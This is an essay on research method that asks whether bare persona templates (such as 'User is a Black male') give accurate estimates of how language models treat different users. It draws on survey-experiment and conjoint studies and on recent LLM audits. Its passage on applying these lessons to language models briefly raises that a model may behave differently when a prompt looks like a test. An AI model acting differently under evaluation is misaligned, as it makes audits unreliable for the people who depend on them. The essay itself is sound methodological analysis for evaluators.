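People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how well they would have predicted it. In *The Importance of Item Selection in “Knew‐It‐All‐Along” Studies of General Knowledge*, Winman (1997) tested whether this hindsight bias also depends on the choice of questions. Participants saw questions with their correct answers, such as whether Egypt or Bulgaria has the higher life expectancy (Bulgaria), and said which answer they would have chosen if they hadn't been told.

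Dhami and colleagues report that in the first experiment, 42% of the selected questions produced hindsight bias, compared with 29% of the random ones. Of the 20 participants, 14 were more accurate in hindsight than in advance on the selected questions, but only 3 were on the random questions.

In these experiments, Winman found that hindsight bias disappeared completely only when the questions were random and the same people answered both with and without knowing the correct answers. When different people did the two tasks, the bias remained in their confidence ratings. Winman suggests that answering the questions beforehand helps by making people familiar with the task. Dhami and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they take the experiments to show that representative sampling eliminates hindsight bias.

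The way quiz questions are selected also can't explain hindsight bias outside quizzes. In one early study, students misremembered their own predictions about President Nixon's 1972 visits to Peking and Moscow. A review by Roese and Vohs (2012) cites research on hindsight bias in auditing, business startups and sports. Randomly sampling questions makes the bias look smaller in general-knowledge tests, which had previously shown unusually large effects, but does not show that the bias is an artifact everywhere.

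### Which findings depended on the cases?

Representative sampling most clearly changed the size of an average error when researchers had chosen cases that made the error more likely. A misleading question lowers accuracy without lowering confidence, so a quiz with many such questions directly raises overconfidence. The order of importance of cues was more stable. The arbitrators' cues had the same order of importance in constructed and real disputes, and the same feature mattered most for constructed and real shopping centers. But these comparisons were less rigorous, and the order might change elsewhere.

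Findings about perception may depend less on the choice of cases than findings about reasoning do. Dhami and colleagues cite experiments by the psychologist James Cutting, who found little or no difference between results from representative and selected stimuli. They suggest an explanation from Brunswik, who thought that people make many small errors in perception, whereas their reasoning is often exactly right but occasionally badly wrong. If so, a few awkward cases would change the average more for reasoning. Unusual conditions can still disrupt perception. For example, people recognize a red car as red in poor natural light but may fail to under a sodium street lamp.

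How people receive information can matter too. Hogarth discusses research on rare risks, which people may overweight when they read the probabilities but not when they learn about them through experience.

Differences between groups of people or words also depend on which members of each group the researcher picks. Dhami and colleagues cite a 1999 paper by Gary Wells and Paul Windschitl, who warned against using only one or two male actors to test whether men are more courteous to women than to men, because participants may be responding to something about those particular actors. In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark similarly criticized language researchers for drawing conclusions about language in general from a handful of words. A persona test that uses one first name for each race has the same weakness.

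In the quiz experiments, overconfidence fell with random sampling because quiz writers had favored misleading questions. Writers of bare persona templates may not have done anything similar, so we cannot infer from these experiments whether such templates overstate or understate unequal treatment. But an evaluator who tries many prompts and keeps those with the largest differences between users is choosing cases much as a quiz writer does, and should expect smaller differences in a random sample of conversations.

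## Do written vignettes predict behavior, and does realism help?

Social scientists have long used methods similar to the attribute template. In a factorial survey, respondents judge vignettes, which are short written cases in which the researcher varies several attributes at random. For example, a recruiter might read about job applicants who differ in name, grades and schooling. A conjoint experiment also varies attributes at random but usually presents them in a table, often with two profiles side by side. Respondents accept or reject each profile, or choose between them.

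Because the attributes vary independently, researchers can calculate the effect of a Turkish name as the share of Turkish-named applicants whom recruiters would invite to an interview minus the share of German-named applicants they would invite, averaged over the other attributes. The profile describes the person being judged, whereas a user persona describes the person asking, but in both methods the researcher changes a few words and compares the responses.

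Sociologists developed factorial surveys in the 1970s to study attitudes and moral judgments. Many researchers now use them to predict what people would do. *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior* (Forster and Neugebauer, 2024) cites a review of 441 such experiments, 45% of which aimed to approximate actual behavior. Only a few studies have checked the predictions against real decisions.

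### Votes on Swiss citizenship

Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held referendums on whether individual immigrants should become citizens. Voters received a leaflet with a short description of each applicant and voted in secret. *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) uses these leaflets to estimate how much each attribute mattered to voters. Country of origin mattered most. Rejection rates were 15 to 19 percentage points higher for applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia than for otherwise similar applicants from the Netherlands. High education lowered the rate by about 3 points, and sex, age and years in Switzerland made almost no difference.

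In 2014, the researchers surveyed 1,979 citizens drawn at random from the same municipalities. Each respondent judged invented applicants, who were described in one of five formats using the seven attributes that had appeared on the leaflets. The main analysis covered people aged 30 or over who said they had voted in the referendums. Afterwards, they tried one format on students and staff at a university in Zurich.

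| Survey format | Average error in an attribute's effect (points) | Largest error (points) | Respondents who accepted every applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two applicants in a table | 2 | 9 | 56% |
| Two applicants in paragraphs | 3 | 15 | 63% |
| One applicant in a table | 5 | 19 | 70% |
| One applicant in a paragraph | 4 | 17 | 72% |
| Two in a table, must choose one | 4 | 21 | Not possible |
| Same, with students and staff | 7 | 28 | Not possible |

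The table with two applicants reproduced the main finding, the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav origin, almost exactly. The single-paragraph format looked most like the real leaflet and is probably the most common format in the social sciences, but none of its estimates for country of origin differed significantly from zero.

Hainmueller and colleagues think the reason was attention. Respondents who want to finish quickly can accept everyone, and those who do add nothing to the measured effect of any attribute. If origin changed the decisions of the other 28% of single-paragraph respondents by 20 points, the effect in the whole group would be less than 6 points. Respondents who saw applicants in pairs also spent about 60% more time on the task. The experiment was not designed to test this explanation, and some people who accepted everyone presumably meant it. But across formats, the measured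 effect of origin shrank almost exactly as the share of people who accepted everyone grew.

Even with a good format, the university sample predicted the referendum results less well than the voters did with any format. Students and staff showed no penalty for Turkish or Yugoslav applicants and a 10-point penalty for Germans, who had faced little or no penalty in the referendums.

Even the best format underestimated the overall rejection rate, because people were more generous in the survey than in the voting booth. It predicted that voters would reject 21% of the real applicants, but they rejected 37%. The researchers calculated this prediction from the real applicants' attributes, so an unusual mix of invented profiles cannot explain the gap.

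### What people say and what they do

Hiring studies have been less encouraging. In the best known, by the sociologists Devah Pager and Lincoln Quillian, male college students in Milwaukee applied in pairs for 350 entry-level jobs, using invented résumés, some of which showed a drug conviction. Several months later, interviewers telephoned the same employers and asked how likely they would be to hire an applicant with a drug conviction. Over 60% said somewhat or very likely, whether the interviewer had described the applicant as black or white. But only 17% of the white applicants with a conviction and 5% of the black ones had received a callback or a job offer (summarized in Princeton University's *Employers not as open to hiring ex-cons as they claim*, 2005).

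These percentages are not directly comparable. ICPSR's archive entry for the survey, *Consequences of a Criminal Record for Employment Opportunity in Milwaukee, Wisconsin, 2002*, lists 177 completed interviews, so only about half of the employers took part. The interviewers also asked about hiring, whereas the researchers counted callbacks. An employer could be willing to hire someone with a conviction and still call a different applicant.

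Pager and Quillian also found no association between an employer's answer and the same employer's behavior, and other researchers often cite this as proof that surveys cannot measure behavior. Brauer, Day and Hammond reanalyzed the data in *Do Employers “Walk the Talk” After All* and concluded that the study was too small to detect even a strong association. The survey clearly overstated how willing employers were to hire as a group, but it might still have identified the more willing ones.

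In *What Can We Learn From Factorial Surveys About Human Behavior*, Petzold and Wolbring (2019) randomly assigned 280 students to a survey or a real situation to avoid comparing different kinds of people. Half of the students received an email that was obviously meant for someone else. It told a person with a German or an Arabic name that he had won a scholarship, worth either €897 a month or €100 a month for books, and that he had to accept it within a month. The other students saw a picture of the email and rated how likely they were to tell the sender about the mistake.

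In the survey, 66.5% of the ratings were at the top of the scale, but only 37.9% of the students who received the email replied. The scholarship's value had a similar influence in both groups. Students were more inclined to help when it was worth more, by about 20 points in the real situation. The name had no significant effect in either group, but this agreement is weak evidence because the real situation included only 140 students. The estimated effect of an Arabic name there was −4.5 points, with a margin of error of roughly 18 points in each direction.

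After comparing their results with earlier studies, Petzold and Wolbring suggested that surveys predict behavior poorly when the socially approved answer is easy to give but hard to act on, such as saying one would hire a former offender or hand in lost property. Surveys should do better when people feel little pressure to give a particular answer, as when choosing a home or a used car, or when the approved behavior is easy, such as redirecting a lost letter.

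This explanation fits most of the studies, but it was proposed after the results were known, and it fits the Swiss votes poorly. Petzold and Wolbring count those votes among the topics with few social expectations, but the Swiss constitution prohibits discrimination by origin, and Hainmueller and colleagues had considered naturalization a hard test because respondents might hide their prejudices.

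### A closer test with employers

Forster and Neugebauer tested directly whether written vignettes predict behavior. In 2022, they sent 3,002 fictitious applications to German companies advertising apprenticeships. Eight weeks later, they invited the same companies to an online survey, without mentioning the earlier applications. In the survey, 480 recruiters each judged eight applicants, for a total of 3,840 ratings.

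To make the survey realistic, the researchers studied real applications and interviewed 16 job counselors and recruiters. Each applicant in the survey had a short cover letter, a résumé and a school certificate. Recruiters first rated all eight applicants and then decided whom to invite, much as they would at work.

The results still did not match. A Turkish name reduced the chance of an invitation by 7 points in the real applications but made no difference in the survey (0.1 points). Recruiters might have been hiding a prejudice, so the researchers also varied an attribute employers can openly consider, whether the applicant had started college and dropped out. Real employers invited these applicants 2.8 points more often than applicants who had only finished school, a statistically insignificant difference, while recruiters in the survey invited them 5 points less often. The gap between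 the real and survey results was statistically significant for both attributes.

Forster and Neugebauer then looked for a group of recruiters whose survey answers matched the real decisions. They analyzed those least inclined to give socially desirable answers, those who took longest, those solely responsible for hiring, and the 61% who said the profiles closely resembled their usual applicants. They also ran one analysis using only the first profile each recruiter saw, and another comparing the survey with the real decisions of only the companies that had answered it. None of these analyses brought the survey closer to the real decisions.

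The average invitation rates, however, were fairly similar, at 54% for the real applications and 59% in the survey. The best Swiss format, by contrast, produced accurate effects but the wrong overall level. A test can therefore get the average right and the differences between groups wrong, or the reverse.

None of the proposed explanations covers all of these results. Inattention explains the differences between the Swiss formats, but the slowest recruiters in the German study did no better than the fastest. Social pressure could explain why discrimination by name disappeared, but not why college dropouts did worse in the survey. Forster and Neugebauer suggest it might matter that a real interview takes up a company's time and money. The results may also differ because the Swiss voters' real task was already very close to a vignette. They read a few facts about a stranger and answered yes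 or no, while a recruiter with a vacancy has to compare each applicant with real competitors and meet deadlines.

### Three meanings of realism

The German study was realistic in some ways and not in others. People use the word "realistic" for at least three properties of a test:

- Detail is the amount of information in a case and the vividness of its presentation.
- Plausibility is whether a case could exist and seems believable to the respondent.
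- Match to the real distribution is whether a whole set of cases has the same mix of attributes, and the same correlations between them, as the reference class.

A test can have one of these properties without the others. A three-page biography of a 16-year-old with two doctorates is detailed but implausible. Each of the 9,450 decision questions described earlier may be plausible on its own, but together they make every combination of age, gender and race equally common. The bar graphs in the highway study had very little detail but matched the real distribution. Brunswik's argument was mainly about the distribution, whereas advice on writing vignettes is often about detail and plausibility.

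### More detail, smaller effects

Many methodologists recommend rich scenarios. *Best Practice Recommendations for Designing and Implementing Experimental Vignette Methodology Studies* (Aguinis and Bradley, 2014) describes carefully constructed, realistic scenarios as a way to combine experimental control with results that hold outside the experiment. Others go further and replace the text with virtual reality. Hubbard and Aguinis (2023) point out that this lets researchers watch what people do in a situation instead of asking them to imagine it. But virtual reality changes both the vividness of the scene and the kind of response researchers record, so if it predicts behavior better than text does, either change might be the reason.

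*Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design* (Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of detail by repeating well-known political science experiments in shorter and longer versions, with over 4,000 respondents each. In one experiment, people judged a trade deal that would give the United States either many more jobs than the other country or far fewer. Some read only these facts, and others also read background information. The researchers distinguished "filler", which should not affect how people think about the deal, from "charged" information, which might. In another experiment, people said whether they would support a nuclear strike after learning that a conventional attack had either a 45% or a 90% chance of success.

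More detail made the effects smaller. In the nuclear scenario, the chance of success had less influence on people who read the long version. In the trade experiment, charged information significantly weakened the effect of who gained more, but filler did not. Extra detail never reversed an effect. People who read the longer versions were also worse at remembering the fact the experiment varied, which probably explains part of the difference.

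The researchers describe this as a matter of dose. If a vignette contains only two pieces of information and one is the treatment, respondents receive an unrealistically strong dose of it. The same could be true of a prompt containing only "User is a Black male" and one sentence about weight loss.

But a smaller effect is not necessarily more accurate. These experiments show that detail changes the answers, but they had no real behavior to compare against, so they can't show whether detail improves them. In the Swiss study, the single paragraph gave smaller effects of origin than the paired table, and the smaller effects were wrong. Brutger and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the amount of detail to suit the purpose. A sparse design makes it easier to detect an effect, and a richer one may be better for judging how much the effect matters relative to other considerations.

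The kind of detail matters as well as the amount. Brutger and colleagues cite research by Bansak and others, who added irrelevant attributes to conjoint profiles and found that respondents could handle more of them than one might expect before becoming careless. They also found that people associate some apparently harmless details, such as a politician's previous occupation or number of children, with the qualities under study. Adding an occupation to make a persona more lifelike may likewise change what the model infers about the user's income or knowledge.

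### Plausibility and the mix of cases

To test plausibility, Brutger and colleagues varied which country was building nuclear weapons in the scenario. Participants read about Syria, an unnamed country, an invented country called Malaguay, or Bolivia, which the researchers chose because it did not fit the story. The choice of country did not significantly change how much the conventional attack's chance of success affected responses. In all three experiments, telling participants that a scenario was hypothetical also made no difference.

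Real names did matter when people already had strong feelings about the person named. In the third experiment, respondents learned that a politician from the other party had endorsed an immigration policy. The endorsement had a larger effect when it came from Donald Trump or Joe Biden than from an invented politician. Endorsements from lesser-known senators had about the same effect as those from the invented one.

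These findings suggest that a slightly odd case does little harm. Consistent with this, the German recruiters found the profiles typical and still did not answer as they had acted. But a retired 16-year-old is closer to a contradiction than a Bolivian nuclear program, which is only surprising. A respondent who sees a contradiction might ignore one of the attributes or assume that the researcher made a mistake, and the measured effect of that attribute would then mean little. Researchers can remove such combinations, but this makes the remaining attributes partly correlated, as age and occupation would be if every teenager in a test were a student.

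The Swiss study also shows that a test can sometimes predict real behavior without a realistic mix of cases. The researchers chose the applicants' attributes at random rather than in the proportions found among real applicants, and the best format still came within 2 points of the real effects on average. This can happen when the effects of different attributes add up, so that a Turkish applicant faces about the same penalty whether highly educated or not. If the penalty depends heavily on education, the average penalty will depend on how many of the applicants are highly educated. Evaluators rarely know in advance whether one attribute's effect depends on another.

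### Which lessons apply to language models?

A person can say one thing in a survey and do another at work. A chatbot doesn't have this divide, because its answers to a test and to a customer are both text produced in response to text. If the model, its settings and the entire input are the same, the probability of each possible answer is the same too. The model also has neither the expense of an interview nor the privacy of a secret ballot to make it act differently from what it said. The gap between what people said and did in the hiring studies is therefore not in itself a reason to distrust persona tests.

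A similar gap can arise if evaluators ask for a different kind of answer from the one users receive. Pager and Quillian counted callbacks but asked employers about hiring. Similarly, the weight-loss test asked for a yes or no, while a user would normally get several paragraphs, in which the model could recommend a doctor more or less urgently. Asking a model whether it would treat two users differently is even further from the real situation, because this measures how the model describes itself. If a model can take actions, such as booking an appointment, evaluators should record the action as well as the text.

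The larger problem is that a bare template omits inputs a deployed model may receive, such as a system prompt, stored memories and a long conversation. Testing a model through the API without the company's system prompt is like giving the Swiss survey to students, because the respondent is not quite the one whose behavior the researcher wants to predict. A model might also behave differently if a prompt looks like a test, and a stock sentence about race and sex could make it look like one.

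Some of the mechanisms found in people have only rough counterparts in models. A model does not get bored after eight profiles, but it may recommend a doctor to almost everyone. A yes-or-no question would then hide differences, as happened with respondents who accepted every applicant. A model does not have to remember a persona line as a person would, so extra text need not weaken the line's influence for that reason, but it might if the other information competes with the persona or makes it redundant. The experiments on detail therefore give reason to suspect that bare templates exaggerate an attribute's influence, but only tests on models can confirm this.

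Such tests are easier to run than the studies of voters and recruiters. Researchers can replace the bare line with the system prompt, memories and earlier messages that the model would receive in a conversation with a real user, while keeping the model and the question fixed. They can also run both versions on the same model without the first affecting the second, which is impossible with a recruiter who remembers the earlier application.

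## How can a bare attribute template give a wrong estimate?

An estimate can be right as an answer to one question and wrong as an answer to another. Researchers therefore need to name their estimand, the exact quantity they want to estimate. An evaluator who adds "User is a Black male" to a prompt might want any of three:

- The statement effect is the change in the answer to a given request when the prompt states the attribute and everything else stays the same.
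- The average effect in use is the statement effect averaged over the requests that members of the group really make. It counts as zero whenever the model doesn't receive the statement.
- The total gap is the difference between the answers that members of the group get and the answers that other users get, whatever causes it.

A template directly measures the statement effect for the requests the evaluator chose. The mistake is reading that result as the average effect in use or the total gap.

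### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a chatbot receives only legal and coding requests. It gives a cautious answer, such as advice to consult a professional, to 20% of legal requests and 5% of coding requests. Adding a statement to the prompt that the user has attribute A raises the rate for legal requests by 10 points, to 30%, but doesn't change the rate for coding requests.

An evaluator writes 100 legal and 100 coding prompts and runs each one with and without the statement. The average effect is (10 + 0) / 2 = 5 points, which is correct for this set of prompts.

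In real use, 30% of group A's requests are legal. If every request from the group included the statement, the average effect would be 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 = 3 points. But only 5% of the group's requests in each topic include it. The average effect in use is therefore 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 points, and the template's result is 33 times as large.

The total gap between group A and other users also depends on what the other users ask. 10% of their requests are about legal matters and none state attribute A, so they get cautious answers 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5% of the time. If nobody in group A stated the attribute, the group would get cautious answers 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 5 = 9.5% of the time. The statements raise this to 9.65%. The total gap is therefore 3.15 points, of which 3 come from differences in what the two groups ask about.

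Other assumptions move the three quantities in different directions:

| Assumptions | Template result | Average effect in use | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 5 | 0.15 | 3.15 |
| The same 5% of requests include the statement, but all of them are legal | 5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| The statement has no effect | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Group A's requests are 80% legal and all include the statement | 5 | 8 | 18.5 |
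| Group A's requests are 10% legal and other users' are 30% legal | 5 | 0.05 | −2.95 |

The template's estimate can therefore be too high, too low, or in the wrong direction. In the last row, stating the attribute makes the chatbot more cautious, yet group A gets fewer cautious answers than other users do.

If legal questions call for caution, a gap caused by topic is arguably not unequal treatment, because anyone who asked the same question would get the same answer. But if the chatbot is needlessly cautious about law, group A is harmed more because it asks more legal questions, and a test that gives both groups identical requests can't detect this.

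Real conversations show a weaker version of the pattern. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, added the same advice questions to the end of more than 34,000 conversations between people and chatbots. Younger users talked about job searches more often, and conversations about job searches led to lower salary recommendations. With Gemma, one of the three models, recommendations for two users from the same demographic group differed by $1,494 on average if they had discussed the same topic and by $1,678 if they had discussed different topics. When the two users came from different groups, these differences were only $14 and $3 larger, respectively.

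However, including topic in the statistical analysis reduced the influence of demographic features by only about 14%. "Topic" meant the subject of the earlier conversation, and the study used the same final questions for every user. It therefore left out the source of the 3 points in the invented example, which is that groups ask different questions.

### How the mix of cases changes an average

The general formula comes from work on conjoint experiments by de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022), in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*. Adapted to prompts, it uses x for everything in a prompt except the statement, and τ(x) for the statement effect on prompts of that kind. R(x) is the share of such prompts in the researcher's test, and P(x) is their share in real use. Each sum runs over all kinds of prompt:

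Average effect in the test = Σ τ(x) × R(x)

Average effect with the real mix = Σ τ(x) × P(x)

The second average minus the first is

Σ [τ(x) − τ(x₀)] × [P(x) − R(x)]

where x₀ is any one kind of prompt, chosen as a reference. Subtracting τ(x₀) doesn't change the total, because the shares add up to 1 in both distributions. But it makes clear that the two averages can differ only if the effect varies between kinds of prompt and the test has the wrong mix of them. In the example, with coding as the reference, the difference is (10 − 0) × (0.3 − 0.5) = −2 points, which takes the average from 5 to 3.

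This average still assumes that every prompt includes the statement. To get the average effect in use, we multiply each term by d(x), the share of the group's requests of that kind for which the model receives the statement:

Average effect in use = Σ τ(x) × P(x) × d(x)

A chatbot with memory complicates d(x), because a user who mentions an attribute once may have it attached to many later requests.

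Few survey researchers have paid attention to the mix of attribute values. De la Cuesta and colleagues reviewed conjoint experiments in political science journals from 2014 to 2018 and found that 88% made all values of each attribute equally likely. Fewer than 4% gave a theoretical reason in the main text for the distribution they used.

They then reanalyzed an experiment by Ono and Burden in which 1,583 people chose between invented political candidates with 13 attributes. Two-thirds of the invented Republicans were neutral or pro-choice on abortion. Among 296 real Republican legislators, one was pro-choice and two were neutral. With the original mix, being a woman barely changed a congressional candidate's chance of being chosen (−0.09 percentage points). With the attributes of real legislators, it lowered that chance by 1.98 points for Republicans and raised it by 5.69 points for Democrats.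 The original estimate was an average that included many kinds of candidates who are very rare in reality.

These figures are less certain than they look. De la Cuesta and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the original answers and simulated new experiments from it. Reweighting the original data instead gave similar but much less precise estimates. For candidates to Congress and the presidency combined, neither party's estimate was clearly different from zero.

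For presidential candidates, the mix of attributes hardly changed the estimated effect of gender. Women had a disadvantage of about 2.4 points in the original experiment, and the disadvantage was similar with real legislators' attributes, because the effect of gender depended little on the other attributes.

When the mix of attributes does affect the estimate, correcting for one obvious variable may not be enough. For Democratic candidates to Congress, party accounted for less than 20% of the difference between the original and the realistic estimates. The rest was spread over many attributes, most of which contributed little. Similarly, an evaluator who matches only the topics of real requests may still have the wrong mix of lengths, languages and earlier messages.

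### Filling in what the prompt leaves out

De la Cuesta and colleagues also reanalyzed an experiment on party loyalty that varied how much people learned about each candidate. When people saw few other facts, sharing their party raised a candidate's chance of being chosen by about 62 percentage points. When they saw most of the facts, the effect was 38 points. Most of the drop came from learning the candidate's views on abortion and government spending, which suggests that people had been using the party label to guess these views. A bare template is close to the condition with few facts, so a model may use race or age to guess details the template leaves out.

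Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, explain when such guesses become a problem. Two versions of a scenario are information equivalent if changing the attribute of interest doesn't change what the reader believes about the background. Randomly assigning the versions doesn't guarantee information equivalence. A reader who knows which traits tend to go together, and who updates beliefs by the laws of probability, will treat each stated attribute as evidence about the unstated ones. Dafoe and colleagues call this the "realistic Bayesian" model, and it predicts that an experiment will suffer from much the same confounding as an observational study.

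They tested the prediction on 3,080 Americans, who read about a country that was developing nuclear weapons and said whether they would support attacking it. Some read that it was a democracy, and others that it was not. The researchers also asked what the country had been like ten years earlier, which its current form of government could hardly have affected. These questions were placebo tests, so the answers should have been the same in both groups. In the basic version, the answers differed on all ten characteristics. People assumed the democracy had been richer, more Christian, whiter and more likely to be an American ally.

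The researchers tried three remedies:

- Telling people that the scenario was general and not about a specific country made little difference.
- Adding details about trade, alliances and military strength reduced the differences on those subjects and closely related ones, but people still made different assumptions about religion, race and wealth.
- A story in which chance decided the form of government worked best. A gunman shot the president of a fragile democracy, who either survived or died, and in the second case the army took power.

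In every version, people were less willing to attack a democracy. A failure of information equivalence can therefore leave the direction of a result unchanged, so evaluators shouldn't dismiss every template result because the model may have filled in unstated details.

Adding a detail can even make the guessing worse. For example, if the scenario says the country is in the Middle East, democracy becomes stronger evidence about its religion, because democracy and religion are more closely related there than in the world as a whole.

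The same problem affects some persona tests more than others. Tonneau and colleagues' salary questions give the job, type of employer, city, education and experience, so a model has little left to infer about the user's qualifications. The weight-loss question gives only a symptom and its duration. A model told that the user is a Black man could infer an income, a neighborhood or a medical history, and any of these might change its advice.

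Language models make such associations. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, told GPT-4o-mini to act as a shopper looking at one of 40 products and to fill in what the product had cost last time. When the prompt gave a higher current price, the model filled in a higher past price and a higher price for a competing product. In a real experiment, raising a price today can't change what a shopper paid last time.

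Gui and Toubia then compared the model's purchases with those of about 1,000 people. As the price rose, the people bought less, but the model's purchases first rose and then fell. When the researchers added a competing product's price to the prompt, the simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than the competitor, as if nothing else mattered. In another test, the researchers gave the model increasing numbers of facts about each shopper. Its predictions improved at first and then got worse, possibly because it gave too much weight to traits that real shoppers would ignore.

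They blame ambiguous prompts. "The product is priced at $4" can mean that an experimenter set the price to $4, or that the price happens to be $4 in some store, in which case the price is evidence about the store. Telling the model that the price was random improved the accuracy of its predictions for every GPT model they tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. This fix doesn't work in a persona test, because no real user's prompt explains that a researcher chose the user's race at random.

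The evidence is indirect. The model was imitating shoppers, not advising users, and although it could fill in a past price when asked, it may not have used one when deciding whether to buy.

A model may fill in attributes that the template leaves out, and whether this makes the estimate wrong depends on the estimand. It doesn't bias an estimate of the statement effect, because it is part of that effect. If "User is a Black male" leads a model to assume a low income and suggest a cheaper clinic, the sentence did change the answer. But it would be wrong to say that the model responded only to race. Some researchers doubt that a pure effect of race is well defined. Dafoe and colleagues point out that it is hard to imagine a lottery that assigns someone's race without changing anything else about them, and they suggest treating the cue as the cause.

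When a model fills in unstated facts, a bare template can also misestimate the average effect in use, because real users often supply those facts themselves. If a user has already mentioned a law practice in Boston, their race gives the model less information about their income than it would in an empty prompt, so the effect of stating it may be smaller. But a real conversation can also contain details that strengthen an inference, as the mention of the Middle East did, so the template won't necessarily exaggerate the effect.

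### Mentioning an attribute for no apparent reason

People usually mention a fact because they think it matters. A reader who sees a stranger's race just before a question about weight loss may therefore look for a reason it was mentioned. The person might be worried about an illness that is more common in that group, or might have had doctors who didn't listen. A model trained on human writing could respond similarly. Part of the measured effect would then come from the decision to mention race, and would be absent if the same information had come up incidentally.

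The choice of comparison prompt can remove some of this error. If one prompt says "Black" and the other says "White", both mention race, so any effect of mentioning race cancels out if it is the same for both. The effect remains when the comparison prompt says nothing about the user. A third prompt that states a surely irrelevant fact, such as left-handedness, would show how much the answer changes when the prompt says anything at all about the user.

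Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five models on hiring, lending and medical triage decisions. They asked each model to rank four applications at a time, with ties allowed. The applications were identical except for one detail. The models tied the applicants every time when the names suggested different races, and also every time in a control where only a hobby or a neighborhood differed. The ties therefore can't show that the models treat race with special care, or that they would ignore it when applicants have different qualifications.

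*FairFund-Bench* (2026) found a similar result when 14 models divided $10,000 among people asking for aid. When the demographic differences were obvious, nearly all the models gave everyone the same amount almost every time. It concludes that tests using cases that differ only in demographics understate the disparities that appear when the differences are less obvious. It also suggests that equal splitting is specific to demographic comparisons. The ties over hobbies don't fit that explanation, although they came from ranking applicants, which is a different task from dividing money.

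In both studies, the model saw several people side by side. A user persona test normally puts each version in a separate prompt, so the model can't equalize its answers by comparing them. The model could still become unusually careful because the prompt mentions race or looks like a test. The template would then underestimate unequal treatment.

Prominence can also have the opposite effect. *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (2024) reports that experiments on choices with many attributes can inflate an attribute's effect and sometimes reverse the direction it has in real decisions, though the effects of some attributes stay consistent.

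An attribute that looks irrelevant may be useful context. Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, give the example of a user who is "VP of Strategy at a consulting firm". This signals high status, but it also gives the model information about the user's work and interests, so a different answer might be better.

### When a template is the right instrument

Suppose a company promises that stating one's religion won't change the legal information its chatbot gives. This promise is about the statement effect, so a template is the natural way to check it. For this purpose, Abeliuk and colleagues recommend keeping the request identical word for word.

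In one part of Vohra and Ravikiran's study, rewording the instructions seemed to reverse the difference between Black and White applicants, shifting it by −0.32 points on a five-point scale. But the applications with Black names in that part were weaker to begin with. When the researchers compared ratings of the same applications, the shift was −0.01. Real conversations vary in far more ways than job applications do, so similar mistakes are easy to make and harder to notice.

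The template is also realistic when a product stores this kind of line in its memory. The evaluator then only needs to reproduce the rest of the input the model would receive.

If the statement effect is zero for every kind of request, the formula gives an average of zero whatever the real mix. To support a claim that the effect is zero for every kind, an evaluator should test a wide variety of requests, including unusual ones, and look at the results for each kind separately. Effects in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, as they did for women running for Congress. Even if the statement effect is zero for every request, the total gap may still not be zero. In the invented example, it was 3 points when the statement had no effect.

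The test must also be sensitive enough to find an effect. Vohra and Ravikiran checked this by planting differences of known size in their data. When they planted a difference of 0.50 rank positions, they estimated it at 0.48. When they planted a difference of 0.10, their estimate was 0.08, which they couldn't distinguish from zero. An evaluator who skips this step may report that a model treats users alike when the test was too small to detect a difference.

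Templates are also useful for testing rare and worst cases. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 comes from a user who states a particular medical condition, and stating it raises the chance of a dangerous answer by 50 percentage points. This adds only 0.005 percentage points to the average rate of dangerous answers, and a random sample of 1,000 conversations would probably contain no such user. But ten million conversations would include about 500 more dangerous answers. An evaluator should write these cases deliberately and report how the model handles them, without presenting the result as typical. De la Cuesta and colleagues accept that researchers may want to study profiles that are rare or don't exist, such as tax plans that no legislature would pass. They ask only that researchers choose the distribution for a reason and check whether the results depend on it.

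Templates can also help estimate the average effect in use if the evaluator puts them in real requests. De la Cuesta and colleagues describe a mixed design, in which researchers assign the attribute of interest evenly and draw everything else from the real distribution. For a chatbot, this would mean sampling real requests and running each one with and without the statement. In the invented example, a random sample of 1,000 requests from group A would include only about 15 legal requests with the statement, too few for a precise estimate. The mixed design would provide about 300 legal requests in both versions and estimate the 3 points correctly. To get from 3 points to 0.15, the evaluator would still need to know how often users in the group state the attribute, and in which requests.

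## Do different signals of the same attribute lead to the same conclusion?

An evaluator who wants to add a user's race to a real request has to choose how to signal it. A stated label, a first name, a dialect and a past conversation can all suggest that a user is Black. Most persona studies pick one of these cues and report the result as the effect of race, which is reasonable only if another cue would have led to the same conclusion.

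Tonneau and colleagues tested this assumption with questions about health (such as the one about weight loss), salaries and the law. They recombined the parts of 501 prompts compiled by Kearney, Binns and Gal into 4,440 health, 5,000 salary and 5,000 legal questions. Adding the cues brought the total to 14.8 million prompts, which they ran on Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2.

They signaled race in four ways:

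- An explicit label in a memory line, such as "User is a Black male", with 23 variants.
- A first name in a memory line, such as "User name is Tyrone". The names came from three published lists, with 50 per list for each combination of race and gender.
- A dialect. GPT-5 nano translated the questions into African American Vernacular English (AAVE), for example "I done had unexplained weight loss for two days." A native speaker checked all 546 translated parts and corrected two.
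- An earlier conversation with a chatbot by a Black or White American, from one of two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment.

All but the dialect also signaled gender.

### Do the same answers change?

For each question, Tonneau and colleagues subtracted the model's average answer without a cue from its average answer with one. Suppose that without a cue, a model recommends seeing a doctor for three symptoms 40%, 90% and 60% of the time. With a Black name, the rates are 50%, 90% and 55%, so the deviations are +10, 0 and −5 points. With the label "Black", the deviations might be +20, 0 and −10 points. The correlation between the two sets is 1 because the deviations are proportional, even though the label has twice the effect.

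Deviations for the same racial group under different types of cue had an average correlation of about 0.66, compared with about 0.98 for deviations between Black and White users under the same type of cue. The way the prompt signaled race therefore influenced the pattern of answers more than the race it signaled.

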